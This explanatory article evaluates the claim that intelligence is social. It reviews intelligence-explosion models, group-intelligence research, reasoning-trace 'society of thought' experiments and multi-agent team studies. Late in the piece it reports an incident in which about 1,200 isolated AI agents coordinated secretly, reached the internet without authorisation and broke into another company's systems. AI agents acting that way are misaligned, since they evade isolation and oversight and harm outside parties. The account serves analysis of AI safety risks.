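# James Evans on intelligence as social and plural, and agentic AI

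## The claim that intelligence is social, and the case from history

James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago and a visiting researcher at Google. In 2026 he and two colleagues argued that intelligence has always arisen from many minds interacting. They expect the next great advance in artificial intelligence (AI) to come the same way, from mixed societies of people and AI systems rather than from one superhuman machine. His co-authors were Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who founded the company's Paradigms of Intelligence team. All three belong to that team, so the argument comes from inside a company that builds AI systems.

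The claim appeared in stages. In January 2026, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that some AI models work through hard problems in text that reads like a debate. Early in the year, Antikythera, a research programme that Bratton directs, also published *The Silicon Interior*, a short piece by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. They had been watching Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that the singularity, if it happens, "will not be singular". Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) set out the claim in full in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March.

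A language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it produces answers by predicting repeatedly. Developers then refine it through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they rate highly. A reasoning model also goes through a different round of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and it learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. An agent can start copies of itself and give each one part of the task.

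### The single mind and its critics

The singularity is the predicted point at which AI improves itself until its intelligence far exceeds that of humans. In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast "intelligences greater than our own" and a transition beyond which nobody could see. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats every person at intellectual tasks would design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea of the singularity, and some heads of AI companies now use the word to describe the present.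 Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that we are "in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

Evans and colleagues describe this tradition as a belief in "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence", and they think that belief is almost certainly wrong. Their description is narrower than the literature. Vinge wrote of intelligences in the plural. Ord notes that Kurzweil doubted growth would ever reach a literal mathematical singularity, because a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge. Good's mechanism does not require one machine to do all the designing.

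They make two claims against the idea of a single mind. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can place a machine simply above or below the human level. The second is that human intelligence is already a property of groups, which makes it unclear what "human scale" means.

Ord, who mainly examines how an intelligence explosion would unfold, gives the first claim some support. He points out that researchers don't agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) lean towards the opposite view in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as average performance over every task a computer could pose, with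 simpler tasks counting for more. The score puts all minds on one scale, but no computer can calculate it, and they use it only as a guide.

Their response to the second claim does more damage to Evans and colleagues' argument. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. If human intelligence belongs to groups, one can compare the machine with a group.

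### From primates to language models

The argument relies mostly on history. Evans and colleagues borrow the idea of a major evolutionary transition from biology, in which separate units combine into a larger one, as single cells did to form the first animals. They argue that every earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit of thought rather than an improvement to individual brains.

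They begin with primates, whose intelligence, they write, grew with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. This claim comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis and is meant to show that other minds created the demand for intelligence. It is an odd first example for this list, because Dunbar's hypothesis explains why individual primates have large brains. That is an upgrade to individual hardware, even if the pressure behind it was social.

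Language fits much better. The psychologist Michael Tomasello uses the term "cultural ratchet" to describe how knowledge builds up across generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. The group and its store of knowledge become more capable, while the individual brain stays much the same. Genewein and colleagues give a similar account of the human past: genetic evolution is slow, so culture and the division of labour produced most of the recent progress. They remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food.

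Writing, law and bureaucracy came next, and moved social intelligence out of people's heads and into institutions that coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy; the system "was functionally more intelligent than he was". The example is meant to show that a whole can be smarter than any of its parts, but much depends on the word "functionally". The accounts let people manage more grain than one scribe could have kept in mind, but someone had to redesign them before they could be used for a new kind of problem. Anyone who considers that flexibility central to intelligence will attribute the intelligence to the people.

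Language models are the last step in the series. They learn from the written output of all the earlier stages, so on this account they absorb stored social intelligence rather than abstract reasoning. (Evans had helped set out a version of this idea in a 2025 *Science* article.) This is meant to show that AI continues the series. The account fairly describes how a model's training begins, but it is less true of what happens later. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from whether the attempts succeed. Abilities gained this way owe less to the human record than the phrase "cultural ratchet" suggests.

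### Collective intelligence in human groups

Evans and colleagues cite a 2010 study by the psychologist Anita Woolley and her co-authors to support the claim that intelligence involves the interaction of different perspectives. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use these correlations to calculate a single general factor, *g*. Woolley's team borrowed this method from IQ research to ask whether groups have a similar general factor.

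In the first study, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) describe it in *High-performing teams*, groups of three worked through five kinds of task: visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas, negotiation and setting priorities. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. A second study, with 152 groups and more tasks, gave much the same figure and brought the total to 192 groups. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a separate task afterwards. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was .52 for a game of checkers against a computer in the first study and .28 for an architectural design exercise in the second. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only .15 with *c*. Groups scored higher when their members shared the talking more equally and were better at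 reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes.

If these results hold, a group's ability is more than the sum of its members' abilities, as the *Science* essay's argument requires, but the results are disputed. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected 19 samples with 1,359 groups. They found that Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed in whole or in part. Across the studies that tested prediction, *c* had a pooled correlation of .26 with later group performance, compared with .06 for members' average IQ. The IQ estimate rests on only five samples, however, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at .28. By that earlier estimate, *c* has no clear advantage over average IQ as a predictor.

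Woolley's collaborators have since pooled 22 of their own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found one factor, which explained 44% of the variation. Rowe and colleagues object to this evidence because all of those studies used the same online test battery. In their own experiment, two factors fit the data better than one, but 85 students in 29 groups is a small sample for overturning the one-factor result. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that many people score near the maximum on the eye-reading test, so the test may distinguish poorly between individuals.

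Woolley found that one number largely captures a group's performance across many tasks. Evans and colleagues cite this result in an essay that opens by denying that intelligence is a single quantity, and no replication would remove that tension. A two-factor result would also fit their opening claim better, but they would lose the best-known evidence for their claim that intelligence is social.

### Group size or diet

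The social brain hypothesis is more contested. It rests on the finding that primate species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) revisited the question using a much larger sample of species and more recent evolutionary family trees. They controlled for body size, since big animals have big brains, and for shared ancestry, since closely related species resemble one another and so are not independent evidence. After those controls, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

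One likely reason is that foraging requires memory. *Why big brains?*, a 2021 comparison of competing models, explains that an animal has to keep track of where food is and when it will be there. But that is habitat difficulty, which Evans and colleagues rule out.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used an even larger sample than the 2017 study, and methods that estimate the effects of adaptation and ancestry together. It found that diet and sociality both played a role. Social life probably did matter, but the essay's unqualified claim that intelligence followed group size, "not habitat difficulty", goes well beyond the evidence, and its only reference for the claim is Dunbar's 1998 paper. All of these studies also measure brain size, which is at best a proxy for intelligence. These problems weaken the essay's wider argument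 only to a limited extent, because the cases of language and writing do not depend on how primate brains evolved.

### An explosion inside one laboratory

Even if the whole history is right, it shows only that past leaps were social, and the next one could still be different. Genewein and colleagues give a reason why it might be. They distinguish three ways in which an intelligent system can improve: changes to its basic design, which they compare to genes; an accumulating stock of knowledge; and specialisation and cooperation. Humans have made little use of the first, because nobody could redesign a brain and evolution is too slow. AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own code, so changes of basic design could matter far more for them than they have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

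Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, describe how AI progress might accelerate if nothing slows it. As AI systems get better at AI research, they would add to the effective research workforce, which would then build better systems that enlarge it again. Once the systems reach expert level at roughly today's running costs, the computers of one leading developer could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The process has begun in a modest way. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

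The mathematics makes plain what is supposed to explode. In the standard model that Ord sets out, $A$ is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, $C$ is the amount of computing power, and the workforce is $L = CA$. Progress follows

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ improves and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, allows for the fact that twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The term $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. Putting $CA$ in place of $L$ gives

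$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With computing power held fixed, growth is faster than any exponential whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Ord notes that this is, strictly speaking, a model of a "labour explosion". It includes neither a single mind nor a measure of intelligence, so the argument that intelligence has many dimensions does not apply to it.

Chan and colleagues measure the same balance between a growing workforce and scarcer ideas with a single number, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when this number exceeds 1. They cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though they say the data are thin. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But other constraints could well slow it, since experiments need computing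 power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Ord adds that each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, which rules out a true singularity but still allows a period of extremely fast growth.

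The idea that superintelligence might not require a single giant mind is an old one. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a standard statement of the worry about runaway AI, included "collective superintelligence", a system of many lesser intellects that together far outperform anything that now exists. Genewein and colleagues also allow that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

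The thesis's implications for an intelligence explosion therefore depend on whether a million copies of one model, in one company's data centres, count as a society. Evans and colleagues appear to think they do, since they describe a future in which agents split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine the results. If copies do count, an explosion inside one laboratory would confirm the thesis, so the thesis is no reason to fear such an explosion less. If copies do not count, because they lack the "distinctive" perspectives on which the essay relies, then Evans and colleagues need an argument that copies could not do the research, and they do not give one.

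Evans and colleagues' best reply is that a million researchers are not yet a research organisation. Somebody has to divide the work, settle disagreements and notice when half the researchers are pursuing the same mistaken idea. Evans and colleagues are right that AI developers have made little use of what social scientists know about this. Genewein and colleagues concede that today's AI collectives often gain from working in parallel and not from real specialisation, and that nobody knows how far copies of one model can get beyond that. People also still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, as Axios reported in August 2026. These are good reasons to doubt the fastest forecasts, but they give little reason to think an explosion is impossible. In the model above, better organisation raises $\lambda$, so if developers took the essay's advice and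 built better-organised societies of agents, they would make runaway growth more likely.

Evans and colleagues also write that the idea of a single mind "leads to policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". They name no such policy, and the proposals of Chan and colleagues do not fit the description. These include standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, outside auditors, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and isolated networks for testing. Each would make as much sense for a swarm of agents as for one machine. Some come close to what the essay recommends, such as government use of AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government. That a technology may never exist is also a weak reason not to prepare for it, since people prepare for many disasters that may never happen.

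The essay is more convincing about where to look for trouble. Chan and colleagues recount an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A safety test that examined one agent at a time could easily have missed this kind of behaviour.

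But plurality may not last. Chan and colleagues warn that governments, companies and rival states can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far cleverer and more capable than the rest. Evans and colleagues want many minds, human and artificial, to check one another's power, which requires rough parity between them. A fast enough intelligence explosion in one laboratory would end that parity.

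## The evidence from inside reasoning models

The historical argument is about groups of people, but for AI, Evans and colleagues rely on what happens within a single reasoning model. The model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Kim and colleagues use the term "society of thought" for a trace that reads like a debate. They measured how common such debate is, then ran experiments to test whether it helps models reach correct answers.

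### Scoring the traces

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller QwQ-32B, were reasoning models. The researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each comparison model matched its counterpart in size and family and had learned to follow instructions, but had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model.

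Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four "conversational behaviours" in every trace. Reasoning models write longer traces, which have more room for each behaviour, so the comparison adjusts for length as well as for the problem. The table shows how much more likely the reasoning model's traces were to contain each behaviour at least twice, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen |
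|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another approach | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The figure for conflict in R1 is not statistically significant, which is awkward because conflict is the behaviour that most resembles debate. R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as V3's on average (3.2 against 1.5), but the difference largely disappears after adjusting for length. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems. Traces on graduate-level science questions averaged about six conflicts, compared with half a conflict for simple true-or-false expressions, though these counts are not adjusted for length.

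Gemini's counts agreed closely with GPT-5.2's, with a mean of .86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with a human rater ranged from .63 for question-answering to .86 for conflict. The checks covered only 80 traces, but they suggest that Gemini applied the definitions fairly consistently.

The definitions are a bigger problem. Gemini's examples of conflict included "Wait, that can't be right" and "No, actually", which people also write when they correct their own sums. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of how reasoning behaviours relate to accuracy, lists very similar phrases as signs of self-correction.

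Kim and colleagues also scored the traces using Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for coding small-group discussions. Two of its twelve roles make little sense without another person: showing solidarity, which includes helping and rewarding others, and showing antagonism. Both averaged 0.00 per trace in R1 and QwQ. The traces were full of information, opinions and suggestions, along with agreement and "tension" (which includes expressing uncertainty), all of which can occur when one person thinks aloud.

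### Counting the voices

Gemini next estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned every passage to one of them. It also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. It found about three perspectives per trace in the reasoning models and between one and two in the others. It found five perspectives in R1's trace on a chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and an expert who recalled similar reactions, but only one in V3's trace on the same problem. The perspectives in R1 and QwQ also varied more in expertise and in four of the five personality traits, especially neuroticism and agreeableness, but less in conscientiousness.

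To test this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini the transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at .86 with the true numbers. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Its estimates of how much the speakers' expertise varied correlated moderately (.55) with the variety in their biographies. Kim and colleagues report no comparable test of the personality scores against real people's personalities, so these scores are the least reliable of the measures.

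Every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not show whether Gemini finds several speakers in a text by one person. Gemini's instructions made this error likely, because they listed words such as "but" and "wait", and moves from calculation to verification, as possible signs of a new perspective. A student who solved a problem and then checked her answer could be counted as more than one speaker.

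### Adding surprise to a small model

Counting can show only that conversation and accuracy are correlated. To test for causation, Kim and colleagues altered a model while it was running. They used a distilled version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training a smaller model on R1's output. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with R1's 671 billion.

As a model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks these lists down into features, each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. From 32,768 features Kim and colleagues picked one that is active on words such as "Oh!", where somebody expresses surprise or realisation. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational. They then added this feature at every step:

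$$h'_t = h_t + s\,d$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the model's activations at step $t$, $d$ is the direction that represents surprise, and $s$ is the strength. A positive $s$ adds surprise and a negative one suppresses it.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. One might try 30 − 25 = 5 and then 5 × 4 = 20, but adding the remaining 3 gives only 23. It helps to work backwards from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8, and 30 − 25 + 3 does, so the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Finding it involved checking a result, abandoning a route and reasoning back from the target. Kim and colleagues call these "cognitive behaviours" and count them separately from the conversational ones.

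The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles without steering. Adding surprise at a strength of 10 raised this to 54.8%, and suppressing it by the same amount lowered it to 23.8%. When surprise was added, all four conversational behaviours became more common, and the model checked its results almost six more times per trace.

One puzzle was to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model wrote a short solution that used numbers it had not been given. The steered model wrote a long trace full of "wait" and "another idea", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The accuracy figures are not adjusted for trace length, so part of the gain may come from trying more combinations.

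Kim and colleagues also checked whether steering any feature would have worked as well. They compared 300 randomly chosen conversational features with 300 non-conversational ones, and the conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points more. That is far less than the 27.7 points gained from their hand-picked feature. The comparison is also imperfect because the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences and the others did not. A feature that acts where a new step of reasoning begins might help for that reason alone.

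### Rewarding correct answers

In the training experiments, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Countdown to Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model trained only to predict text. Accuracy made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts became more common. Shifts of approach increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased. This is the study's best evidence that models can become more conversational without being rewarded for conversation.

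To illustrate the change, Kim and colleagues print a trace from step 120 in which Gemini found two personas. The model writes "we", which they read as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group, though mathematicians also write "we" when they work alone. The puzzle was to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. After eight failed attempts, the model concludes that this might be impossible, but 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14. One failure can't establish average accuracy, but it shows that a model may write phrases like "Again, no luck" because it is stuck.

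Kim and colleagues then tested whether training a model on dialogue first would help it learn Countdown. A larger Qwen model wrote correct solutions to the same problems in two forms, as a conversation among two to four characters and as a monologue. One copy of the small model trained on 500 of the dialogues and another on the monologues, and both then practised Countdown as before. At step 40, the dialogue version solved about 38% of puzzles and the monologue version 28%.

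In Qwen the two versions ended up at similar accuracy, so dialogue made learning faster without raising the final level much. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size from another family, learned more slowly, and the gap between versions widened. Its accuracy was 11% with dialogue and 5% with monologue at step 70, and 40% with dialogue and about 18% with monologue at step 150. With only two small models, it is hard to tell which pattern is typical.

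Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" made the difference. But the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of voices. In a dialogue about number theory, one character wrongly rules out a pair of numbers and another corrects the mistake, which doesn't appear in the matching monologue. The instructions for writing the dialogues also stated that disagreements can help. The dialogues therefore included examples of how to catch an error, a useful skill in Countdown. A fairer comparison would have used monologues in which one voice makes the same mistakes and corrects them.

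A final experiment tested whether the benefit carries over to another subject. Models that had trained on Countdown dialogues learned more quickly to classify political claims as true or false than models without that training. This experiment had no monologue group, so the result may show only that some prior practice in reasoning helps.

### From "more than 20%" to "causally accounts"

The *Science* essay summarises all this in one sentence, which says that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks". It names DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but neither experiment altered either model. The steering experiment used a model roughly one-eightieth the size of R1, and the training experiment used even smaller ones. Countdown is also an unusually favourable test, because most of the skill is trying again after a failure. Making a model more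 likely to try another idea should help less with a question that depends on knowing some chemistry.

The essay leaves out caveats that Kim and colleagues include. They point out that the training experiments used small models and simple tasks, and they write only that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it may be more than a by-product.

The evidence for the large models is a statistical analysis that divides the accuracy advantage among possible routes and attributes "more than 20%" of it to social behaviours. In a different abstract on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues put the share at "over 60%", and their abstract for the ICML conference gives no figure. The paper's supplement is also inconsistent, putting the part of the advantage that does not pass through any measured behaviour at 0.06 in the text and 0.25 in a table. Social behaviours would explain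 more than half of the advantage if the first number is correct, and about a quarter if the second is.

More surprisingly, the same table shows that traces with more conflict and more shifts of approach were slightly *less* likely to reach the right answer, when compared on the same problem with length and the other behaviours held constant. Answered questions and positive roles, mostly agreement, were associated with higher accuracy. These figures do not support the claim by Evans and colleagues that conflict in societies of agents is "not a bug but a resource".

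The suppression result is also a problem for the essay's claim. If conversation were responsible for the model's ability, removing it should have lowered the model's score by much more than 3.3 points. A defender could reply that the unsteered model conversed little on these puzzles, so there was little to remove, or that other features produce the same behaviour. The first reply is plausible, but it would mean that the model solved its original 27% with little help from conversation. The steering result therefore shows that making a weak model doubt itself and try again can help it a great deal, but it doesn't explain why R1 does better than V3.

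### Where the conversation comes from

Evans and colleagues also write that "None of these models were trained to produce societies of thought", but this is doubtful for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it built the model, describes starting with thousands of examples that showed "a conversational, human-aligned thinking process" before using reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that some of these examples were traces from an earlier model that human annotators had corrected, and that the exact make-up of the set is unknown. "Conversational" may mean only that the examples were informal and easy to read, so DeepSeek did not necessarily teach R1 to debate, but R1 is still poor evidence that the behaviour arose by itself.

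The earlier model, R1-Zero, is much better evidence. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with rewards for accuracy and format alone, without any examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It learned to check its work and explore alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Together with the Qwen experiment, this makes it likely that rewarding correct answers is enough to bring out something like conversation. Kim and colleagues did not score R1-Zero's traces, although R1-Zero would have made a cleaner comparison than R1.

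A base model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including arguments, interviews and worked solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns the model already produces some of the time. The reward may favour checking and trying again, while the conversational style comes from the way people write when they do those things. Evans and colleagues could accept this, since they think language models absorb the social intelligence stored in text. But it weakens their claim that models are "rediscovering, through optimization pressure alone" that good reasoning is social, because the behaviour of a model that has learned from human arguments is not independent evidence.

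### Whether a trace shows how a model reasons

All of this evidence concerns text that a model writes before it answers, and researchers disagree about how that text relates to the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several reasons for doubt. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. A third team found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some open reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

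Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a model's reasoning text makes a correct answer more likely to come next, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and that the text's meaning hardly matters. If so, adding "Oh!" and "wait" could improve accuracy without any exchange of views.

A trace and an answer can even disagree. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers asked reasoning models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. They recorded each trace's conclusion separately from the model's answer. In some cases the trace still ended with the correct answer, but the model abandoned it in its final answer. This should not happen if the trace is a deliberation that settles the answer.

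Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would", and he dismissed some earlier critical results from Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in obsolete models. The researchers interviewed all accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Kim and colleagues' positive results may not carry over either.

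Despite these doubts, the experiments are evidence that the process that produces conversational text has some connection with solving puzzles, since steering changed the model's internal activations and its accuracy went up. We don't yet know whether the content of the debate matters. Researchers could find out by deleting or rewriting the objections in R1's traces and seeing whether its answers change. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test, and they decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

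No one appears to have repeated the study on a 2026 model. The closest work is *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, which measured how reasoning behaviours relate to accuracy in seven frontier models on difficult science questions. It had to rely on the models' visible responses. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, so outsiders cannot check whether the strongest systems' reasoning resembles a conversation. Outsiders could still repeat the measurements on newer open models, whose traces anyone can read.

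## Societies of people and AI agents, and how to govern them

Evans and colleagues see the debate inside a reasoning trace as a small version of people and agents working together in mixed groups, which they call "centaurs". One person may direct many agents, one agent may serve many people, or many of both may collaborate. Someone might move through several of these groups in a day. They compare such groups to a company or a state, which acts as a single legal body although no member fully controls it.

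### One task, many copies

The design depends on agents' ability to copy themselves. Suppose an investor asks an agent whether to buy shares in a company that has announced a merger. The agent starts three copies, which separately study the regulators' position, the company's official filings and the likely effect on its operations. The copy reading the filings finds a tax arrangement that it cannot assess, so it starts a smaller group, in which one copy argues that the arrangement is legal and another argues that it isn't. When they settle the point, the group sends its conclusion to the copy that started it and disappears. The original agent combines the three reports, and the investor decides whether to buy.

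Evans and colleagues want developers to create such disagreements deliberately, for example by appointing a devil's advocate, and to use what social scientists know about team size, hierarchy and the division of labour. Some researchers have begun to draw on social science. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), on institutions for AI research agents, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's classic work on the norms of science.

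Two of the three authors took the idea further without Evans in September 2026. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive "through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". The essay is about orchestration, which means dividing up a task, giving each part to a suitable model or tool and combining the results. *Agent networks*, a commentary by Neely (2026), an Australian adviser on AI governance, quotes the essay's main claims. Bratton and his colleagues argue that what looks like one agent is a changing combination of models, stored memories and software tools. They also argue that good orchestration can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter, because much of the intelligence lies in the rules and procedures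 that connect the parts. This restates the argument about the Sumerian scribe as an engineering claim that researchers can test.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave a well-known early version of this idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He proposed that simple, mindless processes produce intelligence when they join together "in certain very special ways" (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). The qualification matters because many ways of joining agents together make them worse.

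### When a team beats one agent

The most careful test so far comes from Google and MIT. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim who studied societies of thought) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth had a coordinator and some discussion between members. The researchers ran 260 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent.

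The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much better or worse two of the team designs did relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
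| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, the average effect was −0.3%, so a team chosen at random was no better than a single agent. The financial task resembles the merger example because agents can research news, filings and operations at the same time, and a coordinator can combine the findings. In Minecraft, a player making a wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and then crafts the wall. The teams assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory check to another, though neither task needed its own agent, and they used up their budget on messages. Team members also lose information when they condense what they know into messages, while a single agent remembers everything it has done.

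Debate, the feature that Evans and colleagues value most, had mixed results. Teams of equals did 9.2% better than a single agent at web research and 5.6% better at office tasks, but 5.4% worse at fixing bugs and 41.5% worse in Minecraft. Conflict may still be a resource, but it did more harm than good in bug fixing and Minecraft.

Evans and colleagues can fairly reply that these results support their long-standing argument that organisation matters a great deal. The results fit less well with their claim that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems rather than a better single model. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' statistical analysis, more capable models scored higher, while the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks. As models improve, they will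 exceed that threshold on more tasks, and teams will then be useful mainly for the hardest work.

The study has limits that favour the essay. No team had more than four agents, and the models date from 2025. The equal budgets isolate the effect of organisation, but people often use teams to apply more computing power to a problem at once. Teams of thousands of newer agents could behave quite differently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports on somewhat larger teams that built web applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This measures expense, not the quality of the software, but it fits the old complaint, which the title refers to, that adding human programmers to a late project makes it later.

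None of this tests centaurs, since the teams contained no people. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas helped organise a working group on the subject in September 2026. The group's members are now seeking money for research on centaur systems, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026). Google paid for part of the meeting.

### Whether copies can disagree

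The *Science* essay's argument depends on agents having distinct perspectives, but most agents in the society it describes would run on a few models, and copies of one model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. In the teams Kim, Gu and colleagues studied, 41% to 50% of subtasks went to more than one agent, by one of their two definitions of overlap.

Evans helped produce evidence that AI can narrow a community's interests. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They mapped the papers so that those on similar topics lay close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches that used AI spread 4.63% less widely. The narrowing appeared in all six sciences and in more than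 70% of their subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but engagement between scientists was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

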